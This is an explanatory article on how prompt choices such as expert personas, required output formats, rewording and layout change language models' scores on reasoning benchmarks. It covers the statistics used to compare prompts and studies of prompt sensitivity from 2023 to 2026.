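# How prompts affect language models' scores on reasoning benchmarks: personas, output formats and no prompt at all

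## What a prompt is in a benchmark run, and how two prompts are compared

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers. An evaluator sends the model each question in a prompt, which is the question plus any instructions, role descriptions and formatting the evaluator has added. A program marks the replies, and the share of correct replies is the model's accuracy. A different prompt can produce a different score from the same model on the same questions. Evaluators routinely have to decide whether to give the model an expert role, whether to require the answer in a set format, and whether to write any standing instructions at all.

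A benchmark score depends on the prompt and other evaluation settings as well as the model, though people who read leaderboards tend to treat it as a fact about the model alone. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came with a claimed accuracy of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, ran the test 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 percentage points. Epoch blames the evaluation settings for the gap but cannot say which ones, because the people who publish scores often leave out the prompt.

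Safety assessments rely on the same kind of score. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. An assessor using such a prompt could miss or underestimate a dangerous skill. It is unclear how often this happens. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the prompt sensitivity of safety scores as a concern that researchers still have to test. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

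### One question, from prompt to score

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models on the April 2025 LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In one question, some scholars hold that Massachusetts, in 1690, was the first government outside China to issue paper currency. A researcher disagrees because the government of New France paid its soldiers in playing cards in 1685. The model must choose which of five assumptions makes the researcher's conclusion follow. The correct answer is A, that the playing cards were made of paper.

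The evaluator's software first assembles the input, usually from two parts. The system prompt, which may be absent, comes before the user's message and gives the model standing instructions. The user message contains the question. The software joins the parts into one sequence, marking where each begins, and splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Evaluators assemble the input differently. Epoch AI leaves the system prompt empty for every model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook for a public leaderboard, specifies a short instruction about answer format directly before each multiple-choice question.

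Generation comes next. The model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls the draw:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at a temperature (T) of 1, the token "A" has a probability of 75% and "C" has 25%. At T = 0.5, the odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1, so "A" has a probability of 90%. At T = 0, the software always takes the most likely token. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, replies can still vary at T = 0, for example because of how providers batch requests. Artificial Analysis uses 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends something else, while Epoch keeps each provider's default.

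The model replies in text, and the scoring program has to find a letter in it. The program at Artificial Analysis looks for the form "Answer: A", then tries eight looser patterns, and takes the last match in case the model corrected itself. Epoch AI is stricter and gives no credit for a reply to GPQA Diamond without the required "Answer:" line. Under this rule Yi-34B-Chat, an old open model, averaged 15% on that benchmark, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. If the program cannot extract an answer, the reply is called a parse failure and usually counts as wrong, even if the model had reached the right answer. Once the program has a letter, it compares it with the key, records a 1 or a 0, and averages over all the questions.

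Here is the playing-card question under four prompts. The wording in three of the rows is Ku's. Ku ran no JSON condition, so that row is an illustration. (JSON is a notation that programs use to exchange data as labelled fields.)

| Condition | System prompt | What a correct reply looks like |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | None. The user message opens "Here is an LSAT Logical Reasoning question. What is the answer?" | Free text, with the letter A somewhere in it |
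| Expert persona | "You are a world-class LSAT instructor who has scored a perfect 180", then a five-step method | An analysis that ends "Answer: (A)" |
| Required JSON | An instruction to return one JSON object with a single field called "answer" | {"answer": "A"} |
| Letter only | "Respond with ONLY the letter of the correct answer", then the five letters | A |

A persona is an instruction that gives the model a role or identity. Ku's persona prompt also tells the model how to work through the question, so a change in accuracy could come from either part. The JSON and letter-only prompts specify an output format, which is the form the answer must take. The letter-only prompt leaves an ordinary model no room to reason in writing, because the first token of its reply is already the answer.

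Reasoning models are different because their developers train them to write out a chain of thought before the final answer, whether or not the user sees it. An instruction to reply with one letter therefore restricts only the text after the thinking. All eight of Ku's models are reasoning models, but their providers expose the thinking in different ways. OpenAI returns only a summary of GPT-5's thinking. DeepSeek returns R1's full chain of thought in a separate field. Alibaba's QwQ-32B writes its thinking and its answer into a single stream with tags around the thinking, so a scoring program that ignores the tags could pick up a letter rejected during the thinking instead of the final answer.

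### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks recur in the research on prompts. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems with numerical answers. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from high-school math competitions. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. MMLU also has four options per question and covers 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams. MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, has ten options, so the expected score from random guessing is 10% rather than 25%. LSAT questions have five options and test either logical reasoning or reading comprehension.

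Frontier models, meaning the most capable models at the time of a given study, now score close to the maximum on most of these benchmarks. Artificial Analysis has retired MATH-500, removed MMLU-Pro from its index in January 2026, and dropped GPQA Diamond in September as saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5 answered 98.8% of Ku's larger set of 1,037 LSAT questions correctly with no system prompt, so no prompt could have raised its score by more than 1.2 percentage points. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. An experiment at the ceiling can still detect a prompt that lowers the score, but it is close to useless for finding out whether a persona helps.

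### Three meanings of prompt sensitivity

Researchers use "prompt sensitivity" for a change in average accuracy, for a change in which questions the model gets right, and for a change in the ranking of models. A change in ranking requires a change in some model's accuracy, which on a fixed set of questions requires some answers to switch between right and wrong. But a new prompt can switch answers without changing the average, or change averages without changing the ranking. Two studies may therefore disagree about whether the same model is prompt-sensitive and both be correct, because they measured different changes.

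The simplest way to compare two prompts is by average accuracy. If a model scores 84% with one prompt and 80% with another, the difference is 4 percentage points. For many prompt variants, which put the same question in different words, layout or framing, *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures the spread by the standard deviation of the accuracies.

A prompt can change a model's results on individual questions without changing its average score, when gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long strings of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions. GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro without the strings, and its average change with them was 0.0 points. The researchers then measured the size of the change on each question, ignoring whether it was a gain or a loss. After they subtracted the amount that random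 sampling alone would produce, 4.3 points remained.

Rewording a question might affect a model differently from adding pseudo-words. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested rewording in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using paraphrases they had checked for identical meaning. Their 13 models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, were already dated. Accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% on the original GSM8K questions and 82.1% when the researchers took its majority answer across paraphrases, but the majority answer differed from the original answer on 12.7% of the questions.

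Leaderboard readers mostly care about ranking. If a new prompt lowers every model's score by 5 points, all the accuracies change but the order does not. Faghih and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lunardi and colleagues, that paraphrasing questions lowered scores significantly but left leaderboard positions largely intact. But a shift of a single point is enough to swap two models that were nearly level. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models by how often they gave harmful replies, using 12 different prompts for the judge, the model that grades the replies. The replies themselves stayed fixed. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical order. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, and the reversals came from models in the middle.

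*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that the right prompt could put any of six models in first place, including models that came last under the default prompt. But these were small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search and do not write answers. The result is therefore little reason to expect the same of a frontier model on a reasoning benchmark.

### Two prompts with the same score

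Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, once under a plain prompt and once under a persona prompt, and gets 80 right each time.

| | Persona prompt: right | Persona prompt: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt: right** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Plain prompt: wrong** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two prompts have the same accuracy but disagree on 20 questions. Each of those 20 is a discordant pair, a question answered correctly under one prompt and wrongly under the other. This also happened in real data when Ku shuffled the answer choices on the 1,037 LSAT questions. QwQ-32B scored 93.2% with both orders, but it got 32 questions right only in the original order and 32 right only in the shuffled one. Such flips do not prove that the prompt changed the answers, since some answers would also change if the evaluator ran the same prompt again.

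McNemar's test checks whether two prompts differ in accuracy. It uses only the discordant pairs, which are the questions the model answers correctly under one prompt but not the other. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that the remaining questions carry no information about a difference. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) sets out the exact form of the test, in which each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either prompt if the prompts are equally good.

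A fair coin would, on average, give a split of 10 to 10. With a split of 15 to 5, the scores would be 85 and 75, and a fair coin produces a split at least that lopsided only 4% of the time. That 4% is the p-value, and a difference is usually called significant if its p-value is below 5%. A common approximation is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two discordant counts. Here it gives 81/20, or 4.05, just above the 3.84 that corresponds to 5%. A split of 10 to 0 would produce the same 10-point gap, but with a p-value of 0.2%. Readers therefore can't run the test if a study publishes only the two accuracies.

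Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more prompts on the same questions. A small p-value means that at least one prompt differs from the others in accuracy. It does not identify which one, so the analyst must then compare the prompts in pairs.

An equivalence test checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The usual form, TOST (two one-sided tests), assumes the difference is at least as large as the margin, then tests whether the data rule this out in both directions. Ku set the margin at 2 percentage points, so a pair of prompts passed only if the data ruled out both a rise and a fall of 2 points or more.

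Equivalence needs a separate test because a non-significant difference does not show that two prompts perform equally well. In the toy example, if the 20 discordant pairs split 14 to 6, the scores are 84 and 76 and the p-value is 12%. An analyst would have to report no significant difference between two prompts that are 8 points apart, even though the data are compatible with a large effect as well as with none.

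One of Ku's small models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, shows both possibilities. On a test of 77 questions, shuffling the answer choices moved its score from 53.2% to 64.9%, a change that was not significant by McNemar's test (p = 0.078). On the larger set of 1,037 questions, the two scores were 63.2% and 63.1%, so the gap of almost 12 points was probably noise, but the 77 questions alone could not have shown that. Even the larger set did not establish equivalence. The model flipped on 259 questions, and with that many flips chance alone moves the difference by about 1.6 points in either direction (the square root of 259, divided by 1,037), which is too much to exclude a true effect of 2 points. GPT-5 flipped on only five questions and passed the equivalence test.

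## What theory predicts about wording and accuracy

A language model computes its answer from the exact tokens in the prompt, so any edit changes the scores it gives to the candidate answers, even if the meaning stays the same. Most of these changes don't affect the final answer, because they are too small for another candidate to overtake the highest-scoring one.

### The gap between the top two answers

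Take a question with two options, of which A is correct. A convenient unit for the model's preference is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. At a temperature of 1, this equals the difference between the two scores:

log-odds = ln(P(A) / P(B)) = z_A − z_B

Suppose a new wording lowers the log-odds of A by 0.5 on two questions. The model started with a gap of 0.2 in favour of A on one and 4 on the other.

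| | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds after the shift | −0.3 | 3.5 |
| Probability of A before | 55% | 98.2% |
| Probability of A after | 43% | 97.1% |
| Answer at temperature 0 | changes from A to B | stays A |

The same shift changes the first answer but not the second. If the software samples at a temperature of 1, the shift gradually lowers the probability of A, by about 12 percentage points on the close question and 1 on the other. A shift of 0.5 towards A would correct the answer to a question on which B had been narrowly ahead, so one change of wording can make some answers right and others wrong.

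In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They removed accents or apostrophes from French questions, or added typing errors. For each model, they sorted the questions it had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by the gap between its top two probabilities. In five models, the group with the smallest gaps contained 83% to 97% of the correct answers that became wrong after the edits. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, it contained 63% to 73%. If the gap were irrelevant, the figure would be about 25%.

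Rewritten sentences give a similar result. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied six kinds of rewrite to 500 MMLU questions and tested them on Qwen3-32B, with its thinking switched off, and Gemma 4 31B. About 8% of the rewrites turned a correct answer wrong for Qwen, and about 7% did for Gemma. The gap on the original question helped predict these failures. A randomly chosen failure had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen success 86.9% of the time for Qwen and 78.7% for Gemma, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the changed answers may have been justified, because an AI reviewer later judged that three of the six kinds of rewrite did not reliably preserve the task.

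The gap cannot be the whole explanation. Qwen got 92 of the questions right under some rewrites and wrong under others, although the gap on the original question was the same each time. The rewrites must have shifted the scores by different amounts or in different directions.

### The model as a function

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to put a limit on the size of the shift. They treat the model as a continuous function. Its input is the hidden state h, the list of numbers the model holds at a given layer once it has read the prompt, and its output is the log-probability of the next token. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states that differ by Δh. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point, then gives

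Δ log P ≈ g · Δh = ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ

Here g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in h, and θ is the angle between g and Δh. Since a cosine is at most 1, the change in log-probability is at most about ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖. The approximation assumes the two hidden states are close together.

Liu and Chu computed this bound for 11 small models of at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. The language models moved inputs with the same meaning apart, although Liu and Chu had expected a good classifier to pull them together, as an image-recognition network did in their comparison. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the bound from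 rising. Typing errors moved the hidden state furthest in most cases, followed by stray spaces and capitals, then paraphrases.

Liu and Chu also overwrote the hidden state from one prompt with the state from an equivalent prompt, then let the model finish the computation. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log-probability of the correct answer differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49 without the intervention, a factor of about 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the network and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, at three quarters. This is evidence that the distance between hidden states matters, but it is weaker than it looks, because some decline towards the later layers is inevitable. Copying the state just before the output would always make the two predictions identical.

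The bigger problem is that a high upper bound allows a large change but does not imply one. The bound also ignores the angle θ, which turns out to be important. Hu and colleagues took 72 rewrites that had made Qwen fail and moved the hidden state halfway back towards its value for the original question. This repaired 51% of the failures, while random moves of the same size repaired 3%. They had first tried their own straight-line approximation, applied to the answer gap at the middle layer, but it predicted failures with a score of only 0.683, worse than the original gap alone. Their calculation differs from Liu and Chu's, so it does not refute the bound, but it is a reason to doubt that a first-order account can predict which answers will flip.

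A change in the probability of one answer is also different from a change in the gap between answers. Liu and Chu found that the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did, in all but two of their models. But a template that raised the scores of all four letters equally would have a large effect by this measure without changing any answers.

### Interactions between words

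Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked at what happens to individual words and combinations of words. They split the log-odds of the correct answer into a sum of terms, one for each possible combination of words in the question and options. To find the terms, they mask words and record how the log-odds, v, change. For two words a and b, the interaction is

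I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

Their example is the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score v is 0 when both words are masked, 0.1 with only "green" present, 0.2 with only "hand", and 2.0 with both. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.7, the part of the score that appears only when both words are present.

In one example, the model must pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its answer from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The interaction between the words "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06 on a normalised scale, while that between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed.

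Across several models, when a change in the template altered the answer, about half of the important interactions changed sign. Most of these interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues scored this instability from 0 to 2 in 50 open models. The most stable, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, still scored 1.27. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the same series, and models tuned to follow instructions nearly always scored lower than their base models. Adding even one worked example to the prompt also reduced instability.

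The decomposition is an identity, so the terms add up to the model's score for any model and any prompt. It therefore describes precisely what changed, but it does not explain why capital letters disturb the link between "NOT" and "dogs". It also cannot replace measuring accuracy, because large changes in individual terms can cancel in the sum and often leave the answer unchanged.

### Why some problems need written steps

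An instruction to reply with a single letter can lower accuracy for a different reason, because it may take away computation that the model needs. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. Writing more tokens allows more sequential steps, because the model reads each token it has written before it produces the next.

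Suppose each instruction in a long list rearranges five cups in a row. Someone who writes down the order after every instruction needs only the latest order and the next instruction to continue. Without notes, a network could combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the list. A long enough list therefore needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out.

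Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made the argument exact in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Earlier work had shown that a transformer answering at once can solve only problems in a class called TC0, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that how far a transformer can go beyond this class depends on how many steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can follow any list of instructions like the one for the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

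In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for transformers that store numbers at a fixed precision, and also trained transformers on four tasks. Three of the tasks, including the rearrangement task, appear to need serial computation. On these, models without written steps either needed many layers or failed, while models with written steps succeeded with anything above a small minimum number of layers. The fourth task, modular addition, can be done in parallel, so theory does not predict that it needs written steps.

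These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, and they do not guarantee that training finds that setting. The claim that a model cannot solve the cup problem without written steps also depends on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory that most experts believe. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly non-standard architecture for their positive results.

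For benchmarks, the most important limitation is that the results are asymptotic. They describe what happens as the input grows without end, but a GSM8K problem is only a few sentences long. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates figures for Google's Gemma 3 models. The longest chain of elementary operations between one token and the next is at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. One useful step of reasoning may take many of these operations. Even so, the theory does not rule out a large model solving a short word problem in a single pass.

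An instruction to answer with only a letter should tend to lower an ordinary model's accuracy more on multi-step mathematics than on recalling a fact. It should usually have little or no effect on a reasoning model's accuracy, provided the thinking phase stays intact. A required format such as JSON should also usually do little harm if it leaves room to reason before the answer, although constrained decoding can still change the answer by blocking tokens the model would have chosen.

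### Predictions for experiments

Rewording should flip answers most often on questions that are moderately difficult for the model. If a model answers a question correctly under a share p of all equivalent wordings, the probability that one of two randomly chosen wordings gets a correct answer and the other doesn't is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, but only 9.5% when p is 0.95 or 0.05. Questions that a model gets confidently wrong should therefore be stable too, however hard they are. Because the formula is only arithmetic, testing the theory would require measuring difficulty separately, for example by running one prompt many times, and checking whether it predicts flips under other prompts.

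Changes in wording should affect stronger models' scores less on easy tests, because those models have fewer questions on which two answers are nearly tied. If a change flips only 3% of a model's answers, its accuracy can change by at most 3 points. The same model's score could change much more on a harder test. In the French experiment, the heavier edits lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's average probability for the correct answer fell slightly more than Qwen3-14B's, but its accuracy fell about half as much. This fits with the larger model having wider gaps between the probabilities of its answers, rather than with its probabilities shifting less.

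But high accuracy does not guarantee wide gaps. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a medical image model that was 78.7% accurate, yet 74% of its predictions changed when the prompt was reworded.

A persona should add no knowledge, since a line such as "You are an expert physicist" contains no physics. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes prompting as a form of control over a model whose parameters stay fixed. A persona should therefore do little for questions that depend on a fact the model never learned. It could still raise accuracy by favouring an answer the model already ranked near the top, or by leading the model to write out more steps. It could also lower accuracy, for instance if playing a role interferes with recall, as some researchers suspect. The effect of a persona prompt that also sets out a method,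 as Ku's does, is harder to predict, because a method is information about how to solve the problem.

### The size and sign of an effect

None of this is enough to predict the size of an effect on a real benchmark, or even its sign. The gap argument is compatible with a persona that raises accuracy by 2 points, lowers it by 2 or leaves it unchanged. For Qwen3-32B, Yu and colleagues found that the heavier edits changed 1.67% of answers from wrong to right and 2.35% from right to wrong, a net loss of 0.68 points. Predicting those figures would require knowing how many questions had small gaps, which answer was ahead on each, and how far and in which direction the edits would shift the answers' scores.

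Even for a single question, it is hard to predict whether rewording will help or hurt, because the effect can depend on the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues rotated the options of another set of questions through four orders and found 32 rewrites that made Qwen fail in at least one order. Of these, 28 caused a failure in only one order, and none did so in all four.

The gap is also easiest to define when the model answers immediately, as it did in these tests of rewording and typing errors. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and a different word near the start can lead to a different chain of thought. The gap is then the difference between the probabilities of the final answers across all the chains the model might write. An evaluator can estimate it only by running the same question many times.

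## Studies that try many equivalent prompts

Prompt sensitivity became widely known through sweeps, in which researchers ask a model the same questions using dozens or hundreds of prompt variants. The best-known sweeps tested models from 2023 or earlier, mostly on tasks with very short answers. People still quote their largest figures as if they applied to language models in general.

### The sweeps of 2023 and 2024

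Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the layout of the prompt but kept the wording the same. They wrote a grammar that varies a template such as "Passage: … Answer: …" by changing the capital letters, the punctuation after each field name, the spaces or line breaks between fields and the numbering of the answer options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew 10 layouts at random and measured the spread, meaning the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts. The prompts were few-shot, with one or five solved examples before the question.

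The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. In one task with four possible answers, deleting two colons raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would have given 25%, so with the colons the model must have systematically favoured wrong labels.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instruction. They tested 16 open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases, either by rephrasing the original instruction or by describing the task and then writing new instructions from the description. An annotator read them all and removed the faulty ones, which made up 10% for LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and about 16% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder tasks that includes logical deduction. This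 left roughly 240 paraphrases per LMENTRY task and 175 per BIG-bench Hard task, and the researchers ran each on 100 questions. With 14 more tasks that had human-written instructions, the evaluation covered 39 tasks and 6.5 million model answers.

Changing a single word made a large difference, in both directions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction to write a word without a given letter raised accuracy by 46 points for Flan-T5-XL and lowered it by 28 for the smaller Flan-T5-large. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 4% of the time when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% of the time when the two words were in quotation marks. Those two prompts are not quite equivalent, though, because without quotation marks a question about "worm" and "train" could be about the animal and the vehicle.

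The main finding of Mizrahi and colleagues concerned rankings. They treated each paraphrase as a judge that ranks the models, and measured the judges' agreement with Kendall's W:

W = 12 Σ (R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of paraphrases, n the number of models, R_i the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ the average of those sums. If two paraphrases rank three models identically, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, and W is 1. If they rank them in opposite orders, every sum is 4 and W is 0.

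W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the word puzzles and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. In one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first out of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Rankings may have been steadier on BIG-bench Hard because of the tasks' content or, more simply, because the researchers left out the smallest models and added an example of the required answer format to every prompt for those tasks alone.

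He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, made larger changes to fewer prompts. They wrote the same persona, instructions and examples as plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML (Markdown and YAML are two other common ways of marking up text). They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. The study concerns the format of the prompt, not the format required for the model's reply.

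| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (June 2023) | 59.7% (JSON) | 50.0% (Markdown) |
| GPT-4-32k (June 2023) | 81.3% (Markdown) | 77.8% (JSON) |
| GPT-4 preview (November 2023) | 81.2% (Markdown) | 73.9% (JSON) |

He et al. found that the best prompt format for GPT-3.5 was the worst for GPT-4, and vice versa. They picked the best and worst formats to compare after seeing the scores, which makes their p-values too small, but gaps of this size on about 14,000 questions are not luck. Their most dramatic result was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where GPT-4-32k scored 76% with a plain-text prompt and 22% with a JSON prompt. The JSON score was so low because, in most of the failures, the model wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing any code.

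Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measured sensitivity to the prompt question by question instead of comparing averages. They found that larger models were less sensitive, that solved examples in the prompt reduced sensitivity, and that models changed their answers less when they were more confident. The last result fits the argument that rewording a prompt changes an answer mainly when two candidate answers are nearly tied.

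### Why the largest gap overstates the typical one

A spread depends on how many prompts the researchers tried. Suppose that a model's accuracy varies across equivalent prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, in the familiar bell shape. The expected gap between the best and worst prompt then grows with the number of prompts, although the model stays the same:

| Prompts tried | Expected gap between best and worst |
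|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 10.0 points |
| 500 | 12.1 points |

An evaluator who swaps one reasonable prompt for another should expect a change like that in the first row. The last row shows the difference between the two most extreme prompts out of 500. Sclar and colleagues also found that the spread grows with the number of layouts tried, and going from 10 to 20 would raise it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. They therefore correctly describe their 10-layout figures as a lower bound on the full range, but most evaluators don't need to know the full range.

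The 76-point figure also reflects a second selection, since it is the most extreme result from many tasks and settings. The same paper reports an even larger spread from a search of 320 layouts, where LLaMA-2-70B's scores on one task varied by 87.6 points. That model's median spread was 17.1 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56.2 points and the median was 6.4.

Small samples widen the gap between the best and worst prompts further. Mizrahi and colleagues used 100 questions per paraphrase, and a score near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of 5 points. Some of the gap between the best and worst of 200 paraphrases is therefore due to chance, so a standard deviation, or the average gap between two randomly chosen prompts, is a better summary than the maximum gap.

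### Larger sweeps and newer models

Habba, Arviv and colleagues varied five features of the prompt together in *DOVE*, a public dataset of 250 million model predictions. They used 6 ways of labelling the answer options, 7 separators between them, 6 orders, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and either no solved examples or five. The combinations give 6,552 prompts for each of 7,800 questions. All the models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

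On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the accuracy of OLMo (7 billion parameters) ranged from 1% to 99%. However, one of the six answer orders always puts the correct option first, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% under that order. No evaluator would use such an order in a real benchmark, so the range reflects a bias towards certain positions more than the risk of choosing an unlucky prompt. The averages are more informative. For Mistral (7 billion parameters), the best and worst phrasings differed by 8 points after Habba and colleagues averaged over all the other features. Solved examples made scores steadier, though scores still varied by more than 20 points on several datasets.

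Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared ways of reducing the spread, using the layouts and nearly all the tasks from Sclar and colleagues. Batch calibration worked best for eight open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, reducing the spread significantly in six of them. It averages the log-probability that a model gives each answer over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average to remove a standing preference for one label. It works badly when one answer really is much more common than the others, because it then removes a justified preference. Fine-tuning the models on varied layouts raised accuracy but reduced the spread in only one model.

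They also ran 10 of the tasks on two models that were at or near the frontier in early 2025.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen on these tasks, but its spread was about a sixth as large. A ceiling effect cannot explain the difference, because GPT-4.1's scores were well below the maximum. Some individual tasks still had spreads of 8 to 10 points in the two large models. Asking each question under several layouts and taking the most common answer reduced the average spread to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1. Newer models have since superseded both.

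### How much of the spread comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how evaluators score replies. It tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (school science questions), OpenbookQA, GPQA Diamond, NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions, option labels and the way they asked for the answer.

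The researchers scored the open models on the three multiple-choice benchmarks in two ways. The older method, likelihood scoring, ignores what the model would write and takes the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The alternative was to let the model reply freely and have another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether the reply matched the correct answer. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. Rankings became steadier too, measured here by the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order every time:

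| Benchmark | Models | Older scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the older method was a program that extracts the final answer and checks whether it is algebraically equal to the correct one. Its scores were as steady as the judge's, so a careful program can be enough. The improvement also extended to an older model, Llama-2-7B, which was one of the models behind the early results. Its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8.

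This is strong evidence that likelihood scoring can create a large spread, but the comparison changes more than the scoring. When a judge scores written replies, the model may reason before it answers, which likelihood scoring doesn't allow. Some of the templates also suit likelihood scoring badly. One asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and when a model is about to write "I", there is no reason to expect sensible probabilities for the letters A to D at that point.

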